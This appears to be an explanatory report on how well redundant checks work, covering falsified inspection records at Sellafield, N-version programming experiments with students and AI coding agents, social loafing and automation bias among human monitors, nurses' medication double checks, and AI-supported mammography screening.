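The NII's main conclusion was that "a systematic management failure" had allowed individuals to falsify the records, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The NII could not establish a motive, but it named the tedium of the job, the plant's poor ergonomic design and the ease of manipulating the computer records as contributing factors. It also said managers should have found the problem much earlier, according to edie's *Scandinavia, Ireland and Germany express anger at Sellafield safety lapses*.

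The work was plausibly tedious, since each data sheet held about 600 measurements and workers had to collect some 235,000 numbers by hand for the Takahama order alone. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which was supplying the fuel to Kansai, noticed in 1995 that BNFL had not automated this step. BNFL explained that plutonium contamination made it impractical to run cables into the sealed boxes where people handled the pellets.

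Kansai also identified the plant's instruction manual as a cause. It called the laser measurement the "total pellet inspection" and the hand sample an "additional inspection", which Kansai thought would mislead people. It probably did, because workers who read that a machine inspects every pellet have little reason to expect to find anything by measuring 200 of them again. Automation bias and social loafing, which psychologists have measured in experiments, would also make workers take the hand check less seriously, but so would boredom, and nobody at Sellafield tested which mattered most.

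Green Action suspects a less innocent motive, that the plant could not reliably make pellets to the specification. There is some evidence for this. Siemens had relaxed the limit for German fuel from 0.010 to 0.013 millimetres because the plant was rejecting too many pellets, and in 1995 Mitsubishi had doubted that BNFL could keep the diameters consistent enough. Copying figures from a lot that passed saves work and guarantees another pass, so it fits either explanation. Turning a pellet to find a better reading takes extra work, which suggests pressure to pass rather than laziness. Green Action also alleges that BNFL and the NII conspired to deceive customers, but its evidence for this is circumstantial.

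### The argument over safety

The NII concluded that the fuel would be safe to use. It saw "a robust case" for relying on the laser alone, because the gate was designed to reject any pellet that was the wrong size or that the laser had not measured. It also cited the other checks during manufacture.

Greenpeace's *Eight key issues which the NII report on Japanese MOX fuel* (2000) lists seven lots that passed the laser check and then failed the hand sample. Together they contained 21,000 to 28,000 pellets. If the gate had worked as the NII described, an accurate hand check should have passed all of them.

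When Greenpeace asked about such discrepancies, the NII's directorate replied that the sample was "by nature a diverse check", so its result might differ for several reasons, and that the arrangements were a matter for BNFL and its customers. Hand measurements do have their own errors, and a pellet slightly outside a customer's limits is not necessarily dangerous. But the results might also differ because the manual check had found something the laser missed.

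One possible reason emerged in March 2000, a few weeks after the NII published its report. The NII had written that the laser measured each pellet at three points along its length, but all three were within 2 millimetres of the middle of the 13-millimetre pellet. If the ends were wider or narrower than the middle, the laser could miss the fault on every pellet, while a worker measuring nearer an end could catch it. Kansai said that BNFL and its customers had agreed to this arrangement in 1995. The NII had not known about it.

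BNFL maintained that the diameters were so consistent that the ends needed no separate reading, and the chief inspector told a parliamentary committee that the change did not affect safety. Green Action objected that he said this on the day the news broke, before his staff could have worked through the consequences. In May an MP asked Liddell whether pellets that should have failed the manual check had been wrongly approved. She replied in Hansard that all the pellets had already been through the automatic check and that the NII considered the fuel safe, but she did not say whether any had been wrongly approved.

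Experience in reactors provides little evidence about the safety of pellets with copied inspection data. The German fuel had run since 1997 without safety problems, but BNFL reported copied diameter data for only one of its lots, and said that those pellets had passed a real check first. Kansai withdrew its application to load the Japanese fuel. The seven lots do not prove that any of the fuel was dangerous, but they make it hard to accept that the laser alone guaranteed that pellets met the specification.

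### What the hand check was worth

If the critics are right about the seven lots, and all seven were among the 204 made for the Takahama 4 reactor, the hand sample rejected about 3% of the lots that the laser had passed. At that rate, about one of the 31 lots with copied data would have failed if workers had actually done the check. The number would be higher if workers tended to copy data when they expected a lot to fail, and lower if they copied only to save time.

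The copying also destroyed evidence about the laser. Every genuine manual measurement tested the laser as well as the pellets, because a disagreement between the manual and laser readings meant that one of them was wrong. The copied sheets recorded agreement where nobody had made a comparison, so anyone who used them to judge whether the laser could be trusted by itself would have overestimated its reliability.

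Unlike the checks that failed at Diablo Canyon, Sellafield's second check used a different method and did not depend on the first one's result. But workers treated it as a formality. When workers believe a check adds nothing, they may record it as done without doing it, and then it catches nothing, however good the instrument is.

BNFL could have changed the workers' minds by pointing to the seven rejected lots, which would have been a much better argument for careful measuring than an instruction to do an "additional inspection". If BNFL really believed that the laser caught everything, it could have asked its customers to drop the sample. Keeping the sample in the contract while playing it down in the plant's own manual was the worst arrangement, because customers were relying on a safeguard that the people responsible for it thought unnecessary.

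### Consequences and the automatic remedy

BNFL dismissed four workers according to POST, or five according to Nuclear Engineering International. Its chief executive, John Taylor, left in February 2000. Japan banned further imports of the company's MOX fuel and asked Britain to take back what had already arrived. In Germany, PreussenElektra shut its Unterweser reactor to replace the fuel. The British government had to delay selling 49% of BNFL, a sale it had hoped would raise £1.5 billion. BNFL was still waiting for permission to open a finished £300 million plant that would make MOX on a much larger scale, and it needed orders from the same customers.

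The NII would not let the demonstration plant restart until BNFL had carried out 15 recommendations. More than a year after the discovery, BNFL had still not satisfied the NII on the last one, according to The Independent's *BNFL has still not met key point in Sellafield data scandal report*. The regulator later accepted that BNFL had completed all 15. The building still holds nuclear material. ONR's *Sellafield* (2026), an inspection report by Britain's current nuclear regulator, covers preparations in April 2026 to remove packages from a store there.

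Among other changes, the NII wanted instruments to send the sample measurements straight to the computer, so that nobody had to type them. This would remove much of the tedium and make copying harder. But according to Green Action, it would automate only one of 15 quality-control checks, and workers would still enter the results of the others by hand. Automatic records can also be wrong. COGEMA, BNFL's French competitor, reported a software fault in its secondary tests at about the same time.

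Automating the sample check could also make it less useful. If BNFL replaced the hand measurement with a second laser that measured the same narrow band around the middle of each pellet, the records would be harder to falsify, but both checks would miss misshapen ends.

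## Experiments on people who check separately and together

Unlike the Sellafield case, experiments can separate the effects of boredom, trust in equipment like the laser, and reliance on another check. Researchers have tested whether people who work separately make the same mistakes, whether people try less hard when they share a checking task, and whether two people resist a machine's bad advice better than one.

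### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

The best-known test of whether people make errors independently used programmers rather than inspectors. It is relevant to checking because one of the strongest checks is to have a second person redo the work and compare the answers, as the outside engineers did at Diablo Canyon. This catches an error unless both people get the same thing wrong.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, by evaluating 15 conditions such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and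 answered their questions only by email. Each program then had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

The researchers then ran each program on a million further cases. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Most of the programs, 23 in all, were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed.

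Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on software research, calculates that two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times if their failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two cases.

Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than that average suggests. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million tests, and an Irvine program failed on all of those 323, although it failed on only 936 tests in total. Independent programs with those failure rates would have failed together about 0.3 times on average. A shared teacher can't explain the overlap, because all the common faults in the researchers' preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

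The mistakes were subtle. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student checked whether the angle they form is zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong on a computer with limited precision. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave very similar answers, as Eckhardt and Lee's model of varying difficulty would predict. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group had several faults in common with others.

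About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that one reason for this high share may be that compilers and routine tests catch slips peculiar to one person but miss shared misconceptions. If so, a checker late in a long process faces errors that are more alike, and harder to see, than the ones people originally made.

### The critics and the reply

The experiment annoyed supporters of N-version programming, the method of running several separately written programs and voting on their outputs. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA had helped to propose the method. He and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph argued that Knight and Leveson had not really tested it. They said that the programming was casual classroom work, that there were too few acceptance tests and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. They also cited their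 own experiment at UCLA, in which only one pair of identical faults was found among the 82 removed from six programs before acceptance.

Knight and Leveson answered these points in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs failed on average 0.07% of the time, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they conceded that the UCLA test cases might have been unusually hard. The specification for the six UCLA programs was 64 pages long, compared with six pages for theirs, largely because it prescribed how to do the calculations, which left programmers less room to differ. Counting identical faults also does not measure how often programs fail together. In the 1986 experiment, faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs, caused failures on the same inputs.

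Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson counted a failure of the voting system whenever a majority of programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed. This definition is right for an aircraft that needs a correct output to keep flying, but it could exaggerate the problem for checking, because a checker only has to notice that two answers disagree. It probably doesn't here, since the researchers got the same results when they repeated the vote separately for each output. Each output was a yes-or-no answer, so two programs that were wrong about the same one necessarily agreed with each other.

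The best answer to the critics came from a different experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. A NASA-led team that included Kelly, one of the critics, had programmers at four universities write 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's. After 921,000 test cases, the team also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. The criticism that students are not professionals has some merit, but it applies to the UCLA experiments too.

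In 2005 Lyu still called the correlation of faults debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, written with Cai and Vouk. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence failed for their particular problem. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* raises a stronger objection to relying on independence. Aviation regulators want the most critical failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. No practical experiment could show that programs fail independently at such low rates, so anyone who relies on independence there is assuming it.

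### Checks that look inside

Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall followed up with *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990). They asked 24 programmers to write checks that would run inside existing programs for the interceptor problem and flag apparent errors. The programmers first designed checks from the specification alone, then added more after reading the code.

Programmers varied greatly in how well they wrote these checks. Some potentially useful checks caught nothing because they were in the wrong place, and many raised false alarms. Yet the checks found faults that voting among 28 versions had missed over a million test cases. The checks could examine intermediate steps, while voting compares only final results.

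### The same problem, forty years later

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original specification for the interceptor problem to AI coding agents, software that writes and revises programs with little human help. They used five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200-case test.

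The table compares the two experiments. The last two rows are averages over every possible trio of programs, with each trio deciding by majority vote. The trio predictions and the 1986 trio result were calculated from the published counts.

| Per million test cases | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
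| Cases on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures per voting trio | 37 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 1 | 0.3 |

Voting helped in both experiments, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Three student programs voting together failed about one-nineteenth as often as one alone, while the product rule predicts less than one six-hundredth as often. The AI-written programs failed less often individually than the students' programs, but trios of them failed more often than trios of student programs because they more often failed on the same inputs. The two experiments drew their test cases differently, so this comparison is only approximate.

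Many of the AI-written programs made the same mistake when deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them, so these programs wrongly reported that the points did not fit. When two programs in a trio make this mistake, they outvote the third. Voting worked very well when only one program in a trio failed. One program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the average of 387 failures, but no trio failed more than 419 times.

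Using different suppliers did not prevent the overlap. Of the 158 pairs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same cases. Ron and colleagues note that the underlying models share much of their training text and some ancestry. They also traced a smaller group of failures to an ambiguity in how the specification treats angles. Knight and Leveson had thought that the specification caused none of the common faults they found.

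### When people know that someone else is checking

Each student in the 1986 experiment wrote a whole program and had nobody else to rely on, but people who share a check usually know they are sharing it. Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin have spent years testing whether knowing this makes people try less hard.

Most of their experiments simulate the control room of a chemical plant. Participants order chemicals, which requires mental arithmetic, and open and close valves to replace coolant. Meanwhile, they supervise an automatic system that diagnoses the state of reaction chambers and proposes what to do. To verify a diagnosis, a participant has to click on two readings, and the chamber disappears after five seconds if nobody starts. The researchers use these clicks as a direct measure of effort. Some participants believe they alone are responsible for this task. The researchers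 tell others that a partner is checking the same system at the same time.

Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, divided 46 people into three groups. Those who believed they had a partner verified fewer diagnoses than those working alone and were more likely to miss a surprise failure. The effect was smaller in the third group, whose members also had a partner but expected to see their own results afterwards.

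Even if each member of a pair checks less, the two together could still check more than one person working alone. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) tested this in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* with 36 people, all but one of them students, who worked for 48 minutes. Out of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully verified 112 on average, while those with a partner each verified 85. When a diagnosis counted as verified if either partner had checked it, the pairs verified 125, but this was not significantly different statistically from the 112 for people working alone.

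That result is too weak to support the common conclusion that two checkers catch no more than one. Two people who each worked as hard as the lone participants, and skipped diagnoses independently, would have covered about 137 diagnoses. The pairs achieved roughly half of that gain, and the experiment, with only 36 participants, was too small to show whether even this was real or due to chance. More worrying, people working alone verified slightly more as the session went on while people with partners verified slightly less, and most of the pairs' early advantage disappeared.

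The 2016 experiment measured how often people checked the automation, but not how many failures they caught, because the automation never failed. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two further experiments that measured both. People who shared the task and expected only the team's result to count found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Even when both members' findings were combined, these pairs did no better than one person. When people sharing the task expected individual feedback, they performed about as well as those working alone, and the pairs did better than one person.

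A second checker can still help when social loafing lowers each person's detection rate by 25%. If a person alone catches 90% of failures, each member of a pair catches 67.5%. Assuming their misses are independent, the pair catches 89%, so the second person adds nothing. But if a person alone catches only 60%, each member of a pair catches 45% and together they catch 70%. Social loafing is therefore most likely to cancel out the benefit of a second checker when one careful person would catch nearly all failures alone.

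If each extra person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%, a crew of two or three is still more reliable than one person, but a larger crew eventually becomes less reliable than one. Cymek and colleagues cite this calculation by Scott Sagan, who studied how nuclear sites are guarded.

### Checking after someone else

In the chemical-plant experiments, the partners checked at the same time and could not see each other's results. In many real double checks, the second person checks after the first and knows what the first one found. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products in turn. Second checkers who saw that the first made almost no errors checked less and less often, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

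The 2023 experiment replaced the first person with a robot. The researchers asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and bad soldering. Each image was blurred except inside a small window that the students moved across it, which let the researchers record where they looked and for how long. Half the students worked alone. The others saw marks on the defects that appeared to come from a robot arm's inspection, which was staged. The marks were right for the first 240 images, but five defects in the last 80 had no mark.

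Students working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, missing about 15%, while students working after the robot found 3.3, missing about 34%. Yet the two groups uncovered equally large areas of the boards, spent the same time on them and rated their own effort similarly. The researchers suggest that the students with the robot looked without really seeing. If so, a supervisor who watched them, or asked them whether they were being careful, would have noticed nothing wrong.

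This evidence is only suggestive. The difference passes the usual statistical threshold only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the robot could not improve performance. Something other than social loafing could also explain the difference. Students working alone had practised finding defects for themselves through three-quarters of the session, while the others had encountered no unmarked defects and so may have been out of practice or have reasonably concluded that there was nothing left to find. In an earlier experiment, people who packed gift bags alongside a robot showed no loss of performance. *Idle Minds*, a conference paper on teams of people and AI, reports an effect that varied with the circumstances.

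### Two people and one misleading machine

The circuit-board result could equally count as automation bias, since the robot's failure to flag a defect misled the students. Psychologists distinguish omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, from commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, review earlier experiments in which people supervised a simulated life-support system with an automated diagnostic aid. When the aid's diagnosis was wrong, between 21% and 75% of participants followed it. Most of them had not examined the readings that would have exposed the error, and people who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to skip this check. In the paper's own experiments, some people also followed a wrong diagnosis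 because they discounted the contradictory readings they saw, and others because they opened the right readings but did not take them in.

*Automation bias and errors* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, tested whether a second person helps with all three problems, by looking where the first did not or by asking an awkward question. It compared two-person crews with people working alone and, according to Cymek and colleagues, found that the crews were no better at avoiding either omission or commission errors. A 2001 study of aircrews by Mosier and others also found no obvious benefit from working as a team.

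Skitka's experiment could not show why crews missed errors, because it did not record how closely each person monitored the system. Each crew member may have left the checking to the other, or both may have worked hard but believed the machine because it gave them the same wrong advice at the same moment. The Lion Air pilots faced a problem like the second one, when one faulty sensor produced misleading alarms for both of them.

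### Telling difficulty from lack of effort

When two checkers miss an error, it may have been hard for both to spot, or easy to spot but neglected. Researchers can find out which by giving the same seeded errors to people who work alone and know that their individual results count. Students working alone found about 85% of the five unmarked circuit-board defects, so those defects were not especially hard to spot, and students working with the robot must have found fewer because of that arrangement. If students working alone had found only one defect in five, closer attention from the second inspector might not have helped much.

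In the Berlin experiment, the prospect of individual feedback was enough to remove the loss. It would not have helped the students who forgot that three points in a line can form an angle of 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed that fault to a lack of understanding of geometry, and a diligent person with the same gap will make the same mistake. The 2026 experiment shows this more clearly, because the coding agents worked separately and had no partner to leave the work to, yet their programs still failed together.

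Each line of research isolates one of these effects almost completely. Verifying a diagnosis in the Berlin control room takes two clicks, and one motivated person could in principle verify every diagnosis, so difficulty has little effect on the results. The programming experiments involve hard problems but no shared responsibility. Real checkers often face hard problems and shared responsibility together. Individual feedback might bring a second bridge reviewer up to full effort, but that reviewer could still miss whatever most engineers with the same training would miss.

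### How far the laboratory results carry

Nearly all the participants were students. Those in the circuit-board experiment all had a background in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, so one might expect them to be warier than most people. The evidence on shared monitoring also comes largely from one research group using variants of one task. Professional experience did not obviously solve either problem. The 2001 study involved aircrews, and one Irvine programmer with more than ten years' professional experience shared correlated failures with a Virginia student who had none.

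Faults were also far more common than in most safety work, appearing in about a quarter of the circuit-board images. An inspector at a nuclear plant may go years without finding anything serious, and so has much more time to conclude that checking is pointless than participants had in sessions of 48 or 90 minutes. Participants also know that researchers are recording them, which probably makes them more careful than they would be on an ordinary shift. On the other hand, a nurse or an engineer has better reasons to concentrate than a student, who endangers nobody by missing a scratch on a picture.

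*Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* (Brewer Gillham, 2023) reports that Linda Onnasch, one of the Berlin researchers, expects the loss of motivation to be much greater in long, routine shifts with little feedback. Her colleague Dietlind Cymek was more cautious, saying that measuring the problem would require tests in real workplaces with skilled workers who routinely work alongside robots.

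## Hospital double checks: medicines and mammograms

Hospitals are among the few workplaces where researchers can measure what a second check achieves, because skilled staff do so many of them. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) cites an Australian children's hospital with 340 beds that gives about 1,800 doses of medicine a day. Its rules require a second nurse to check 69% of those doses. At an average of 6.4 minutes each, the checks take 133 hours a day, or about 17 full nursing shifts. In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each woman's images, and researchers can identify some of the cancers both missed from those that appear before the next screening.

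### Watching nurses check medicines

According to *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), American hospitals began double-checking medicines in the 1960s, borrowing the principle of redundancy from engineering. Nobody had tested whether double-checking reduced errors on real wards. Johanna Westbrook, a health researcher at Macquarie University in Sydney, has since led two of the main attempts to find out.

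In the first, her team followed 298 nurses on nine wards of the children's hospital for 22 weeks in 2016 as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Trained observers recorded each drug and dose and how the nurses checked it, without seeing the patients' charts. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared it with the patient's chart. Any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or the hospital's rules, except in timing, counted as an error.

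| | Doses | Errors per 100 doses |
|---|---|---|
| Double check required and done | 3,332 | 72 |
| Double check required but omitted or incomplete | 231 | 71 |
| Double check optional and done | 416 | 29 |
| Double check optional and not done | 1,161 | 37 |

Nurses completed 93.5% of the required double checks, but the error rate was practically the same with and without them. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the study found that the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the checks may have had a modest benefit that the study could not detect. Nurses skipped a required check for only 231 doses, possibly mainly when they thought the dose was simple.

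The broad definition of an error may also hide some of the benefit of double checking. If everyone on a ward has learned to inject a drug faster than the manufacturer recommends, a second nurse will approve that mistake even if she checks the label and dose carefully.

### "Can you check this morphine?"

The hospital's policy required nurses to check doses independently, without telling each other what they expected to find, and included a flow chart showing how. Of the 3,563 doses that needed a double check, only 36 (1%) got an independent one. Another 92.5% got a primed check, in which the first nurse shares some of the information that the second nurse is supposed to verify.

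A medication safety officer in Halligan and colleagues' survey of English hospitals gave the everyday example of a nurse who holds out a syringe and asks a colleague "can you check this morphine?" instead of "what is this?" The first question contains the answer, so the colleague is more likely to look for confirmation and overlook a sign that the drug is something else.

The 1% figure makes practice look somewhat worse than it was, because the observers called a check primed if the nurses shared information at any step. If a nurse mentioned only the drug's name and let her colleague work out the dose, the check counted the same as one where she read out everything. The team could not tell whether the amount of priming made a difference. The policy also made independent checking awkward by requiring the second nurse to check in the first one's presence.

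Many hospitals give their nurses less guidance than this one did. Halligan and colleagues analysed the policies of 82 English hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. All required double checks for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, and 78% required them for all medicines given to children. But only 63% said the checks must be independent, and 26% explained how to do this or why it matters. Of the 48 medication safety officers who answered their survey, 4% thought staff always followed the policy.

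Workload explains part of the gap. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skip or shorten checks because of interruptions, time pressure, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a free colleague, or because they think the risk is low. Reminders, training or barcode audits increased checking in some hospitals, but the evidence is limited and inconsistent. Studies also often count a documented second check as compliance, although the record does not show whether the second nurse checked independently.

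### Would independent checks work?

The Sydney observations are good evidence that required double checks, as nurses usually do them, prevent few errors. They do not show that independent checks are ineffective, because the 36 independent checks observed were too few to analyse.

Primed checks may still be of some use. When the hospital let nurses decide whether to get a double check, the odds of an error were 29% lower with one, although only seven of those 416 checks were independent. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for one. A nurse who asks because she is unsure gives her colleague a real question to answer, which may focus both of them. But nurses who ask may simply be more careful than those who don't.

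An earlier review that Westbrook co-wrote, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019), found insufficient evidence of a benefit. It covered 13 studies and rated three as good. One of those three linked double checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

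The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation that advises hospitals, read the same studies more favourably. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* counts the results of both good-quality studies of effectiveness as positive. It adds that all seven studies comparing double with single checks found fewer errors with double checks, though several were weak or found differences too small to rule out chance.

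*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), one of the good studies, reports a simulation in which nurses working in pairs found more of the planted errors but still missed many. According to ISMP, in some cases an experienced second nurse talked a less experienced colleague out of a correct suspicion.

ISMP recommends only a few independent double checks, for selected high-risk drugs and tasks, and says hospitals should first consider stronger measures such as barcode scanning. So ISMP and its critics agree that routine double checks on most medicines are a poor use of nurses' time, and disagree mainly about whether to keep requiring them for the most dangerous drugs.

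### Eighty-two nurses and planted errors

In 2026 Westbrook's team published a randomised trial of independent checking. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines in 41 two-hour simulations, one pair in each. The simulations included a total of 640 planted chances to catch an error. Each pair used both single and independent double checks, in random order. The table's last column gives the product rule's prediction, based on how well nurses in each group did alone.

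| Nurses | Errors found by single check | Errors found by independent double check | Product-rule prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

The second nurse helped overall, but only about half as much as the product rule predicts. The pairs missed 22.3% of errors. Swain and Guttmann's formula for high dependence gives 22.5%, though the close match is probably luck.

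Only the experienced nurses showed the benefit. For the others, the fall from 73% to 67% could have been chance. Social loafing seems to be part of the reason, because the less experienced nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when working alone. This must refer to each nurse's own performance, since pairs together did better than single checkers. The difference matters to a hospital deciding whether to drop the second nurse, because patients benefit from whatever either nurse catches.

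The trial did not include primed checks, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from independence and how much from having a second person. Independent checks also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines, and the nurses overwhelmingly said these checks were not feasible on a busy ward.

### Hospitals that drop the second nurse

Westbrook wants hospitals to end mandatory double checks and let nurses decide when they need a colleague. She points to an American intensive care unit for children that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, the unit found no significant change in reported medication errors, deaths or length of stay.

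This is weaker evidence than the Sydney observations, because staff can report only the errors they notice. A second nurse is one of the people most likely to notice an error, so removing her could reduce reports even if errors became more common. Measuring deaths and length of stay doesn't depend on anyone noticing errors, but so many other things affect both that they would probably not reveal a small change in medication errors.

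Double checks also have benefits that error rates do not measure. Halligan and colleagues note that the second signature on a controlled drug helps prevent theft, and that some nurses find a colleague's check reassuring. But the checks can harm patients by delaying urgent medicines.

*Safe administration of medicines intervention* (ISRCTN, 2026), a trial registry entry, describes a study that will test cutting routine double checks in six clinical services at three English hospital trusts. Researchers will watch nurses give medicines before and after the change, so they will not have to rely on reports. The study runs until April 2028 and is meant to prepare for a larger randomised trial.

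### Two radiologists, one image

Two checkers are easier to keep apart in breast screening than on a ward. Both readers see the same mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and neither needs to be in the room when the other reads it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that in the German programme and many others, two radiologists read each examination independently. A consensus conference or an arbitrator may then decide whether to call the woman back for more tests.

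For the readings to be independent, the second radiologist has to reach a verdict without knowing the first. Otherwise, the first verdict can prime the second reader to agree. Disagreement between the readers alerts others to a doubtful case, so if the second reader goes along with a wrong all-clear, the case may never reach the conference.

Double reading still leaves many cancers undetected. In Germany, screening found 69.9–71.7% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. This figure covers the whole process, so it doesn't show how much the second radiologist contributed. To measure that, a programme would have to record both verdicts before any discussion, count the cancers that only the second reader flagged, and subtract any that the conference wrongly dismissed.

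Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 women in a Swiss programme who later had interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 cases (31%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82.

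The 31% probably overstates the share of cancers that better reading would have caught, because the reviewers knew that every woman had developed cancer. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) used an intermediate category, "minimal signs", for images that were neither clearly normal nor clearly missed cancers. Having more radiologists read each image might catch some of the visible cancers, but not the ones that no radiologist can see even in hindsight.

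### MASAI: one reader for most women

A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether most women could safely have one human reader instead of two. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

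In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. This reserved the second human reading for the riskiest cases, much as ISMP recommends for medicines.

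The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Standard screening takes two readings per woman, so this implies about 1.1 readings per woman in the AI group, with roughly one woman in eight getting a second human reader.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
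| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, screening had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.1 per 1,000 screened without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that this difference narrowly missed statistical significance and that the trial's researchers presented it as evidence that detection had not declined. In the full trial, the detection rate was 29% higher in the AI group.

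Most of the gain in sensitivity came from the extra cancers found at screening rather than from a fall in interval cancers. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Even if the interval-cancer rate had not changed, the extra cancers would have raised sensitivity from about 74% to 78%.

Some of these extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier could help the women. Others might never have caused harm, and detecting those is called overdiagnosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, argues that the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since slow-growing cancers can have the same features. Results from the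 women's next screening would help, because earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find then.

### What "non-inferior" means

The trial's main question was whether AI-supported screening led to more interval cancers than double reading. The researchers would accept the new method as non-inferior if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher, a margin of about one extra case for every 2,800 women screened.

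The observed rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Since 18% is within the margin, the trial met its target. But the interval includes no difference, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) nevertheless says that AI-assisted screening "achieved a 12% reduction".

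The AI group also had fewer of the more worrying interval cancers. For example, 38 were larger than two centimetres or more advanced, compared with 48 in the other group. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive, so the difference is also only suggestive.

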